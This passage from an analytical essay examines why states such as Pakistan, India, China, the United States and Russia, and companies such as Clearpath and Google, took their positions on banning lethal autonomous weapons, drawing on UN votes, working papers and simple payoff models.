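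Pakistan's position on another treaty suggests it cares a good deal about who is ahead. It opposes a ban on producing new material for nuclear bombs because the ban would leave existing stocks alone, and Pakistan believes India's stocks are larger than its own. In 2025 Pakistan said that the proposal "seeks to perpetuate existing asymmetries" and would be "cost-free for its proponents". India could make a similar complaint about a ban on autonomous weapons, because it would have to give up more than Pakistan would.

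Pakistan has also acquired armed drones since 2013, some of them made domestically, and it first used one in a strike in 2015. It still called for a ban on autonomous weapons afterwards. This is only weak evidence that fear of being overtaken was not its sole motive, because drones that need an operator do not put Pakistan level with India.

### Cuba, Egypt and the landmine vote

Cuba's complaint has been about inequality between countries as much as about machines. In the 2013 debate, its delegate said that attackers who risked nothing but money could turn any place in the world into "a large and perpetual battlefield". According to a United Nations (2014) record, another Cuban delegate objected to the "great imbalance between industrialized countries and developing countries" in making, owning and selling conventional weapons. By 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview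 of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), Cuba wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, in which it included drones. An objection to attacks by much richer countries would cover drones with human operators, which an objection to machines deciding whom to kill would not.

Egypt has relied more on the moral argument. In 2013 it asked only for further study, mentioning the value of human life, the cost of war and the risk that terrorists or criminals would get the weapons. A year later it wanted a ban. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports Egypt's view that people should never leave decisions about killing or injuring someone entirely to an algorithm. In 2025 Egypt repeated that addressing autonomous weapons should take priority over addressing other military uses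 of AI.

Egypt has consistently made the moral argument, which would apply equally to its own weapons, and this is some evidence of sincerity. But it has risked very little by doing so, because a new CCW protocol would not bind it unless it joined. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a review of 97 countries' positions, noted that Egypt attended the Geneva talks without being a party to the CCW.

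On 1 November 2023 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) lists how each state voted, so the account above can be checked against votes on other weapons.

| Country | First resolution on autonomous weapons | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
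| Egypt | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Cuba | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| India | No | Abstained | Abstained |

Cuba's delegate said that Cuba fully shared the humanitarian concern about landmines but could not give them up while American hostility continued. Egypt's delegate said that the landmine treaty neglected legitimate military uses, especially for countries with long borders. He also complained that the cluster munitions treaty defined the weapon to suit certain producers. He was presumably referring to its exception for some European anti-tank shells.

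Landmines have harmed vastly more people than autonomous weapons have, so a government that put humanitarian concerns first would have had more reason to support the landmine treaty. Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba instead supported action on autonomous weapons, which they did not depend on, and held back on landmines, which they considered useful. Cuba is a partial exception, since it joined the cluster munitions treaty in 2016. The votes suggest that the three governments put defence ahead of concern for civilians when the two conflicted, as Finland and Poland did when they decided to leave the landmine treaty. They do not show that the three governments were indifferent to civilians.

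### India and the technology gap

India once took a position much like Pakistan's. In October 2014 its delegate asked for controls that would not "widen the technology gap among States" or encourage the use of force just because one side could expect fewer casualties. Yet in November 2023 India was one of five states that voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons. The others were Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, and 164 states voted in favour.

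A "technology gap" can be a reason to support a treaty or to oppose one. The gap would widen if the United States and China built autonomous weapons and India did not, but a treaty that stopped India before it caught up would make the gap permanent. India faced the second problem with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised only five nuclear powers. India refused to join, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports.

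India's more recent statements suggest it worries more about restrictions. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the Geneva talks, argued that rules should cover the use and effects of weapons but not the technology in them. India would prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Each country would apply any other rules in its own way, and uncrewed vehicles would be exempt. In another statement to the expert group, India said the underlying technologies help reduce poverty, especially in developing countries, and should not be stigmatised.

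In the working paper, India also uses the argument from dignity to call for narrower rules. It reasons that if the main ethical problem is that machines decide whether people live or die, the rules should cover only weapons designed for use against humans. The Red Cross starts from a similar concern but concludes that states should ban such weapons.

India has military reasons for its caution. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) suggests that autonomous weapons could help India watch its remote, mountainous borders and could keep working where an enemy cuts off communications. These are analysts' inferences, but Indian officials have hinted at similar reasons. Ray (2024) said in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* that countries "inhabit differing security realities" and that any prohibitions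 had to account for the autonomous weapons that armies were apparently already using.

India officially objects that a treaty would be premature. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024), this was because states were still working on a common definition. The expert group's agreement on a description in September 2026 weakens this argument, though India could still say that states disagree about what human control requires. Ray said that India favoured binding arms control treaties in principle but for now could support only a political instrument. Even so, India did not join the political declaration that the United States launched in 2023.

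India abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, objecting to parallel talks outside the CCW and to references to human rights law (India 2024). In 2025 it voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns (India 2025). The change in its vote probably reflects changes in the text more than a change of mind about a treaty, since India still insisted that the CCW was the right forum. The United States had also voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing treaty negotiations. In November 2025, the Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* still described India as "on the fence".

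### Why a country that hopes to catch up may refuse limits

The earlier invented example can show why two countries that are both behind may disagree about a treaty. Winning is again worth 10, losing −10 and racing itself −3. The chance that a rival cheats undetected is q, and such cheating lowers an honest country's payoff by 10.

Suppose one country has only a 10 per cent chance of winning and cannot improve it. It values the race at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 − 3 = −11. The treaty is worth at least −10, so this country would sign even if it were certain its rival would cheat.

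A second country has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, but its economy is growing and it expects a 60 per cent chance in ten years. If it had to race now, it would be in the same position as the original laggard and would accept the treaty if q were below 0.7. If it can wait, the race will be worth −1, and it will accept a permanent treaty only if q is below 0.1, because unlike the original laggard it would be giving up better odds later. This calculation ignores what might happen to the country while it waits.

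The second country could sign now and withdraw later, but withdrawal is politically awkward, and a ban on development would have kept its engineers from learning how to build the weapons. A ban on use alone, which is close to what India proposed in 2025, would suit it better. The country would also gain from delay, so it would have reason to call a treaty premature even if the definitions were ready.

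India's position is complicated because it has two rivals, and it is well behind China but has a much larger economy than Pakistan. A treaty that everyone kept would restrain China, but it would also take away India's likely advantage over Pakistan, and India may doubt that China would comply. Pakistan's main rival is India, which it has little prospect of outspending. This could explain why the two countries began with similar complaints and reached opposite conclusions. However, no published Indian records confirm this explanation, and a preference for forums where India has a veto would also explain some of India's votes.

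### Regional declarations and the Non-Aligned Movement

Most of the countries that support a treaty are not in an arms race. In 2018 the African Group, which represents the continent's states at the UN, called the transfer of life-and-death decisions to machines "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience", as quoted in *The Political Landscape* (2025). In 2015 Ghana had expressed both a moral objection and an expectation of being outmatched when it said that "proponents of these systems believe they will not be the victims".

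In April 2024, a conference of West African states in Sierra Leone adopted the Freetown Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone had been worried about the issue since 2013, when its delegate asked whether killing terrorism suspects outside war zones amounted to execution without trial. But the region was not fully united. Mali and Niger had voted against the UN resolution in November 2023, and in January 2024 they had announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, the regional bloc behind the conference.

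In 2014 Mali warned that autonomous weapons might be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. By 2023 army officers had seized power and brought in Russian fighters, and Mali voted with Russia. The new alliance is a much more likely reason for the change in position than any prospect of Mali building autonomous weapons itself.

In the 2013 debate, the regional group for Latin America and the Caribbean warned of an arms race that would divide states. The Belén Communiqué, issued at Costa Rica's conference in February 2023, called for treaty negotiations to start urgently. That September, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) called for a ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that use force without meaningful human control, and on any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people. It wanted other autonomous weapons to be regulated.

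This limit is consistent with humanitarian concern, but CARICOM also warned that criminals and terrorists might acquire the weapons, which would affect policing and border security. A small Caribbean island is probably more likely to face gangs with autonomous drones than a hostile army. Protecting its people from such gangs is both a humanitarian aim and a national interest.

Habit may also lead governments with a long record of supporting disarmament to back a new treaty without weighing their chances in a race over autonomous weapons. Latin American states agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and African states signed a similar treaty in 1996.

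The broadest support comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 mostly developing countries. Since 2018 it has repeatedly called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Its members include Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba, but also India, so a statement from the movement is poor evidence of what any one member wants. Individual submissions are better evidence. In 2024 Automated Decision Research, which monitors positions on autonomous weapons, examined 58 submissions to the UN from states and groups of states. Of these, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, but only 12 mentioned the need to prohibit weapons that target people.

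### Attempts to predict a country's position

The 2020 review by Human Rights Watch offers a rough test of whether weak countries are more likely to want a ban. Of the 97 countries it covers, 30 had called for one. Fifteen were in Latin America and the Caribbean, eight in Africa, five in Asia and the Middle East, and only two in Europe (Austria and the Holy See).

The review names nine countries developing or investing in autonomous weapons: Australia, China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only China was among the 30 countries that called for a ban, and its proposal covered use but not development. About a third of the other countries, 29 of 88, wanted a ban. Countries with a weapons programme were therefore very unlikely to ask for a full ban, but most countries without one did not ask for a ban either. Ireland and Botswana,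 for example, had raised concerns without supporting one. The coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote the review for advocacy, and it records what governments said without trying to explain why.

Two student projects have looked for explanations. One, from India, tested six possible predictors of a country's position on a ban. It found significant correlations with military requirements and technical capability, but none with ethics and human rights, public opinion, the prospect of selling the weapons abroad, or developing them domestically. The last result is surprising, because few of the countries that Human Rights Watch listed as developing the weapons wanted a ban. It may depend on how the students measured development. Ethics is even harder to measure. A government can treat its own citizens badly and still sincerely object to machines killing people, so the lack of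 a correlation is weak evidence that ethics made no difference.

Harrison Montoya's undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Welcoming the "Killer Robot"* (2024), compared the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt. It considered three explanations (humanitarian beliefs, democracy and the ability to develop the weapons) and concluded that they held up equally well. Five countries are too few to separate three causes, especially since powerful and weak countries differ in so many other ways. Risse's much larger study of UN votes found that having a military rival made almost no difference to support for arms control in general, but it did not cover autonomous weapons.

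Weaker countries do seem more willing to support a ban, but this does not prove that their humanitarian reasons are insincere. If every government in the invented example cares equally about the people the weapons would kill, each subtracts another 2 from the value of racing. If q is 0.2, the treaty is worth −2. A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning values the race at −1 and refuses the treaty, while a laggard with a 30 per cent chance values it at −9 and accepts. Weakness would then correlate perfectly with support for limits, even though both governments cared equally, because the leader would have more to give up.

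The correlation also has exceptions. Austria is rich, technically advanced and under little military threat from its neighbours, yet it introduced the 2023 resolution. Self-interest may make it easy for strong countries, too, to believe that weapons they are good at making will spare civilians.

Fear and humanitarian concern can also overlap. People in countries where foreign drones have operated have seen some of the harm that campaigners elsewhere have to imagine. A Pakistani official who wants to stop foreign machines from killing Pakistanis has both humanitarian and strategic reasons, and statistical comparisons between countries cannot show which matter more.

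## China, the United States and Russia, 2012 to 2025

On 13 April 2018, at the end of a week of talks in Geneva, China's delegation called for a CCW protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked what this covered, the delegates answered that they would ban use but not development or production, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). The campaign still counted China among the 26 countries that supported a ban. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any new law at the same meeting.

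On the same day, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018) compared the two announcements in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and concluded that the proposal was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons.

### China's five criteria

China had made a fuller humanitarian case two years earlier, in the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said that they could not make proportionate decisions and would make wars cheaper and more frequent. It supported a binding protocol on their use, like the one on blinding lasers. It thought national reviews of new weapons were not enough, because they vary from state to state and their conclusions are not binding.

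In its next paper, from April 2018, China left out the call for a protocol and defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. In its working paper of July 2022, China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" weapons and suggested a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which would not cover a weapon that lacks even one of them.

In a hypothetical case, an operator marks out an area of a hundred square kilometres and launches a small armed drone, which searches for people carrying rifles and attacks the first one it finds. Nobody approves the target before the attack. The operator can call the drone back while the radio link works, and the drone's software does not change in flight.

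| China's criterion | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the operator can recall it |
| Impossible to terminate once started | No, for the same reason |
| Indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for rifles |
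| Evolution: it learns by itself, to a degree that exceeds human expectations | No |

The drone meets one of the five criteria, although it fits the description of a LAWS that the expert group agreed on in 2026, and the Red Cross would ban it. Without the radio link it would meet three, and with software that keeps learning in flight it might meet four. A ban that requires all five would still not cover it, because it searches for rifles, even if it often mistakes farmers' spades for them. To meet all five, it would have to kill people regardless of who they were, which humanitarian law already forbids.

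Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that no military appeared interested in a weapon its operators could not stop. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defined an "AI weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The drone in the example would easily meet that definition.

China also described "acceptable" weapons, which must always remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow people to suspend them at any time. This more demanding standard would rule out a drone that keeps hunting for targets after an enemy jams its radio link, an ability that is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. But China wanted each country to choose its own measures for these weapons, so the standard would restrain only countries that wanted to be restrained. China did not explain how to treat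 weapons that fall into neither category, such as a drone that looks for rifles but cannot be recalled.

The criteria are hard to reconcile with the reasons China gave in 2016. A government worried that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers would want limits on machines that are built to tell them apart but do so unreliably, whereas China's ban covers only machines that are not built to do so at all. Humanitarian concern is therefore an unlikely explanation for where China drew the line, even if some of its diplomats share the concern.

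### An attempt to slow the United States

Kania suggested a possible strategic explanation in a 2018 article, but did not claim to have shown it. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", which includes using law to restrict and discredit an opponent. By appearing to support a ban, China could put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion, while keeping its own position vague enough to leave its engineers free.

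China's five criteria would not restrict known American programmes either, so they were an odd choice if the aim was to slow the United States. Any pressure would have to come from the appearance of a ban rather than its content. China has also insisted on holding the talks in the CCW, where the United States can block any decision.

A vote in November 2025 is also evidence against this explanation. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), 156 states supported a UN resolution on completing the elements of an agreement, while the United States and Russia voted against it. China abstained, although a yes vote would have done it little harm and made the United States look more isolated.

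The two announcements of April 2018 may not have been part of one plan either, since the air force could have advertised its drone contest without asking what the delegation in Geneva was about to propose. *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), by the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, includes evidence from Jinghan Zeng, a professor of China and international studies at Lancaster University, who described a tension between China's diplomats and its military. He said that many diplomats would like an international definition and a leading role in writing it, while others in China think that a country with so much money and military capacity would only lose from restrictions.

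### Fear of an American lead

The evidence that China worries about American weapons is much better. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "a growing technological generation gap", and Kania's 2020 report found that Chinese military writers often call the United States the "powerful adversary". *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry partly to the quick American victory over Iraq in 1991 and to later American drone strikes, and concludes that China's concerns are mainly geopolitical. In 2021 China warned that technologically advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". In December of that year, its ambassador told a CCW conference that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported.

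Chinese diplomats have also defended the five criteria in private. In interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), delegates to the Geneva talks said they did not think the definition was narrow. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

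The delegates may well have believed this, though diplomats have a professional reason to defend their government's text. But the American weapons that Chinese analysts have studied are drones and robots that people can switch off, and the criteria don't cover these. Fear of the United States can explain why China wanted to discuss limits, but not why it proposed limits that would miss most of what it feared. The most likely explanation is that China wanted the same weapons itself.

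China's support for a treaty also seems to have cooled as its technology improved. Bode and colleagues attended the Geneva talks and saw no sense of urgency in the Chinese delegation. In October 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature", after states had agreed on what to regulate. This fits the view that China's earlier support came from a fear of being overtaken, but the change is smaller than it looks, because the 2016 paper had already made an agreed definition a precondition for discussing anything else and had covered only the use of these weapons.

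### Reputation and control

China may also have wanted credit for responsible leadership. When China presented its 2021 paper on military AI, China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) praised an effort "to actively lead" international security governance. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, drew a similar conclusion in *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*. Zeng thinks China's interest in the ethics of weapons is part of a wish to shape the rules for AI in general. China has never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but its *Working paper* (2025) for a CCW meeting cited its demining support to more than 40 countries and called its approach to military AI "responsible and constructive".

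Concern for reputation explains China's five criteria well, because supporting a ban on weapons nobody wants earns some praise and requires no sacrifice. It explains the 2025 abstention less well, because a government that cared mostly about praise would have joined the 156 states that voted in favour. Still, abstaining made China look more cooperative than the United States and Russia.

China may also sincerely dislike weapons that it cannot control. Its army is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and Kania thought that commanders who are reluctant to give subordinates much independence would be slow to trust machines. A Chinese chatbot went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. Zeng reported, however, that some officers argue for removing people from decisions as far as possible to gain an advantage over the United States.

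Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute China's ambivalence to the competing activities of people in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. This explanation seems more convincing than a single coordinated plan. Diplomats could support a ban and claim a role in writing it while the military continued its programmes, because the definition kept the two from conflicting. No internal record of the 2018 decision is public, so this is an inference from public papers, a few interviews and what the proposal would have covered.

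### Why the United States opposed a ban

The United States set rules for developing and using autonomous weapons before the Geneva talks began, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the 2023 update contains the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive does not explicitly prohibit any autonomous weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also set up a review process to reduce the risk of weapons hitting unintended targets.

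Much depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the United States called "a flexible term" in 2018. It gave two naval air defence systems, Phalanx and Aegis, as examples of how people and machines should work together. Qiao-Franco explained on Radboud University's website that the United States, Japan, Britain and Canada think careful development and testing can provide control, so software may make the final decision to fire. Other countries want a commander to make that decision.

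The US government therefore preferred national reviews and voluntary standards to a treaty. In a September 2020 statement to the *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it suggested that the group list more risks and ways to reduce them. In February 2023 it launched its political declaration on military AI. A month later a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was.

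That was true in 2023. But an agreed definition would probably not have changed the American position, because the United States also argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians and that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. This is a humanitarian argument against a ban.

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, responded to Chinese and Russian modernisation by announcing a strategy to "sustain and advance America's military dominance for the 21st century". It centred on autonomous systems, robotics and AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had led a government commission on AI. In 2022 they wrote that the best way to deter a great-power war was for the US military to "restore its technological superiority". The word "restore" suggests they thought the US had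 already lost its lead or was losing it.

Bode and colleagues found that American delegates were fairly willing to discuss the risks of autonomous weapons at first, but talked more about the opportunities as Washington became preoccupied with China and Russia. This is reasonable evidence that rivalry hardened the American position, because the delegates changed their emphasis as the rivalry grew, even though they had no need to mention rivals in Geneva. It is not conclusive, because officials who want money for new weapons have their own reasons to describe rivals as dangerous, and the delegates may have become more convinced of the benefits. The change of president is probably a simpler explanation for the American vote against a new UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, since the United States had supported the first one in 2023 under the previous president.

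### Russia's defence of existing law

Russia has opposed new rules more consistently than the United States. In a 2021 working paper, it wrote that humanitarian law applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and does not need to be adapted, and that "the existing legal regulation" was sufficient.

The argument about existing law is partly right. The law already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon, and a treaty that banned only what China proposed to ban would add almost nothing. But the law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, over what area, or how much its user must know about what it will hit. Armies can answer these questions very differently and all believe they are complying. China's 2016 objection to national reviews applies here too.

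Russia's resistance also suggests that it expects to lose something under new rules. If existing law were enough and Russia intended to follow it, a treaty restating that law would do it no harm. Bode and colleagues point to another inconsistency. Russia has called the debate premature, saying that autonomous weapons are a future technology, and in a working paper (Russia 2018) it insisted that existing highly automated systems should not be counted among them. Yet the same paper cited experience with those systems as evidence that autonomy makes weapons effective and suitably selective.

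Russia is more open about its interests when it discusses where the talks should take place. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it wrote that the expert group should maintain "a reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and states' legitimate defence interests, and should decide by consensus. It called moving the subject to another forum counterproductive. China also wants a balance between security and humanitarian concerns. This principle is hard to object to, because the law of war has always allowed for military needs, but a consensus rule lets Russia block any proposal that it thinks gets the balance wrong.

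Russia has not supported limits, though fear of being overtaken might have given it a reason to. It spends much less on military technology than the United States or China, and Bode and colleagues note that its forces made little use of AI in the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, despite years of ambitious announcements. In the invented example, a country in this position accepts a treaty unless its rival is very likely to cheat. Russia may think its rivals are very likely to cheat, or that it can still catch up. Bode and colleagues emphasise that Russia wants to modernise with as few restrictions as possible and that its leaders see it as a great power. Leaders who see their country this way may find it hard to ask for protection from a race.

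### What the three powers said and what they built

Bode and colleagues compared the three countries' statements in Geneva with their weapons programmes. The table gives some of their main examples.

| Country | Position in Geneva | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ban a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons | Loitering munitions (drones that search an area and then crash into a target) that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets |
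| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and new rules are premature | Prototypes of increasingly autonomous weapons, and loitering munitions that it says it used in Syria |
| United States | No ban, because autonomy can reduce civilian harm | The largest spending on related technologies, including more than $2 billion for one AI research programme |

Of the three countries, China has the widest gap between what it says about autonomous weapons and the weapons it develops and sells. In October 2019 it told the UN that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". A month later the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous. Esper had an interest in criticising a competitor, and advertising can exaggerate. In 2023 Zeng thought that people still controlled most Chinese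 systems to a large extent. But China is a leading exporter of armed drones, and some of its models cost $1 million to $2 million, compared with about $16 million for a similar American Reaper. A broad treaty could therefore hurt its drone exports as well as its military plans.

Of the three countries, the United States had the smallest gap between what it said and what it did, since it opposed a ban and openly built weapons that a ban might cover. Its openness did not make it more willing to accept limits. China could say that it kept building to avoid being the only one to stop, but its proposal would have let all three countries continue.

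Bode and colleagues wrote their article to argue for new law. They relied mostly on public statements and press reports, which reveal little about secret programmes or how much autonomy a weapon has. Their finding that all three governments wanted to protect their programmes is still convincing, because it holds for countries that took different positions in public.

The United States is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that fear of losing leads states to seek limits. In the invented example, a leader whose chance of winning falls from 70 to 50 per cent should become more interested in a treaty, because the value of racing falls from +1 to −3. The United States became less interested as it grew more worried. One reason may be distrust. If it puts the chance of undetected cheating at 0.4, the treaty is worth −4, which is worse than racing. It may also believe that it can improve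 its odds. If spending more would bring its chance of winning back to 70 per cent at no greater cost, the race would be worth +1 again, and signing a treaty would mean giving up the chance to recover. Hagel's strategy rested on that hope. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has drawn the same lesson, telling his armed forces that "only the innovators win" in fierce military competition.

While the talks continued, armies were deciding in practice how much human control was enough. Bode and colleagues argue that the use of weapons already in service can set standards no government has announced. Air defence operators often have little time to veto a target the machine has chosen, and may not understand why the machine chose it. As more armies buy such systems, this weak form of control seems more normal. It would probably satisfy both the American requirement of "appropriate" judgment and China's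 requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon.

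## Companies and AI researchers, 2014 to 2026

Armies buy much of their software and many of their robots from private companies, which can refuse to supply them. In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of uncrewed vehicles, became the first robotics company to promise not to build autonomous weapons. In an open letter, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy doubted that a robot could refuse an inhumane order or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He also predicted that people who owned such robots would value human life less.

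Clearpath had military customers and intended to keep them, so its reasons were humanitarian rather than pacifist. Gariepy wrote that the company was putting its ethics ahead of possible future revenue. His description was fair, but the revenue was hypothetical, as it has been for most companies making similar promises since.

### The open letters and the pledge

AI and robotics researchers followed in July 2015 with a letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Several thousand researchers eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as did the businessman Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Their main argument was that if one major power built autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow, and because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They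 warned that terrorists, dictators and warlords would then get the weapons too, and could use them for assassinations or ethnic cleansing.

The researchers also had a professional reason for wanting a ban. They wrote that most chemists do not want to make chemical weapons, and that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building AI weapons. They feared a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would not have covered defensive guns like Phalanx.

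In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, among them Gariepy, Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the parties to the CCW. They said they felt especially responsible because others could turn their technology into weapons. They wanted states to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and warned that despots could misuse autonomous weapons and hackers could take them over. The founders only asked governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers, though newspapers reported the letter as a call for a ban.

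The Future of Life Institute also organised a pledge in July 2018. More than 160 companies and organisations, including DeepMind, and some 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, though nobody checks whether they keep the promise. The signatories gave a moral reason, that machines should not take lives when nobody may be to blame, and a practical one, that the weapons would destabilise every country.

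In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. People had been attaching guns to commercial robots, and the companies thought this was dangerous, raised serious ethical problems and would damage public trust in robots. They did not object to the technologies that governments already used for defence and policing. Their promise covered remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so they were apparently more worried about guns on their products than about machines making decisions.

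| Text | Moral reasons | Arms race | Harm to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath (2014) | Robots cannot judge orders or proportionality | No, though the weapons could spread quickly | No |
| Researchers (2015) | Dictators and terrorists would misuse the weapons | Yes, the main argument | Yes, through a public backlash |
| Founders (2017) | Civilians need protection from misuse | Yes | No |
| Pledge (2018) | Nobody may be to blame when a machine kills | Yes | No |
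| Robot makers (2022) | Armed robots could harm people where they live and work | No | Yes, through a loss of public trust |

The signatories feared the race itself, and none argued that a particular country would win it. People from dozens of countries could not easily have signed any other version of the argument together. Worry about the AI field appears in the two texts written partly for colleagues and customers, but not in the founders' letter to governments. The founders may have left it out only because they knew diplomats would not care about it.

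Researchers have occasionally put pressure on each other. In April 2018 more than fifty of them refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called off the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The organisers gave up almost nothing, but they got a specific promise from an institution with a reason to refuse.

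Signing has been a poor predictor of what people did later. Musk signed the letters of 2015 and 2017 and the pledge of 2018. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, were competing in a Pentagon contest for software for commanding drone swarms by voice.

Some researchers now ask their colleagues to work on arms control instead of signing statements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at a US national laboratory, make an argument about stability much like Altmann and Sauer's. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors had sensors to identify banned Soviet missiles, but nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. Only researchers can supply one, so they have a role in arms control whatever their motives.

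### Google adopts limits and drops them

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in the spring of 2018, and around a dozen resigned. The signers wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", a nearly pacifist reason, and asked for a promise never to build technology for warfare. They also warned their managers that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

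In an email of September 2017, which leaked during the protest, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the contract. She thought the press would seize on anything that looked like AI for weapons. Because the email was not meant for the public, it is fairly good evidence that some people at Google were already worried about the company's reputation.

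Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that excluded weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The exclusion covered far more than autonomous weapons, but it did not clearly cover Maven, which only analysed images. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

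In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. They gave competition between countries as a reason to drop a limit, although the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, both of which Hassabis had signed, gave it as a reason for restraint.

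Google's leaders may well have changed their minds, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and AI had become far more powerful. But the company's commercial incentives had changed too. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, so keeping the limits would have put Google at a disadvantage in competing for defence contracts. Employees also had less power. In April 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which would have been hard to imagine in 2018. Commercial interest explains both decisions more simply than a change of conviction does, because Google accepted limits when its staff could hurt the company and dropped them when they no longer could.

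### What Anthropic refused

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a later dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic as a return to the tensions over Maven. This time the resistance came from the company's leaders, and both sides' documents ended up in court.

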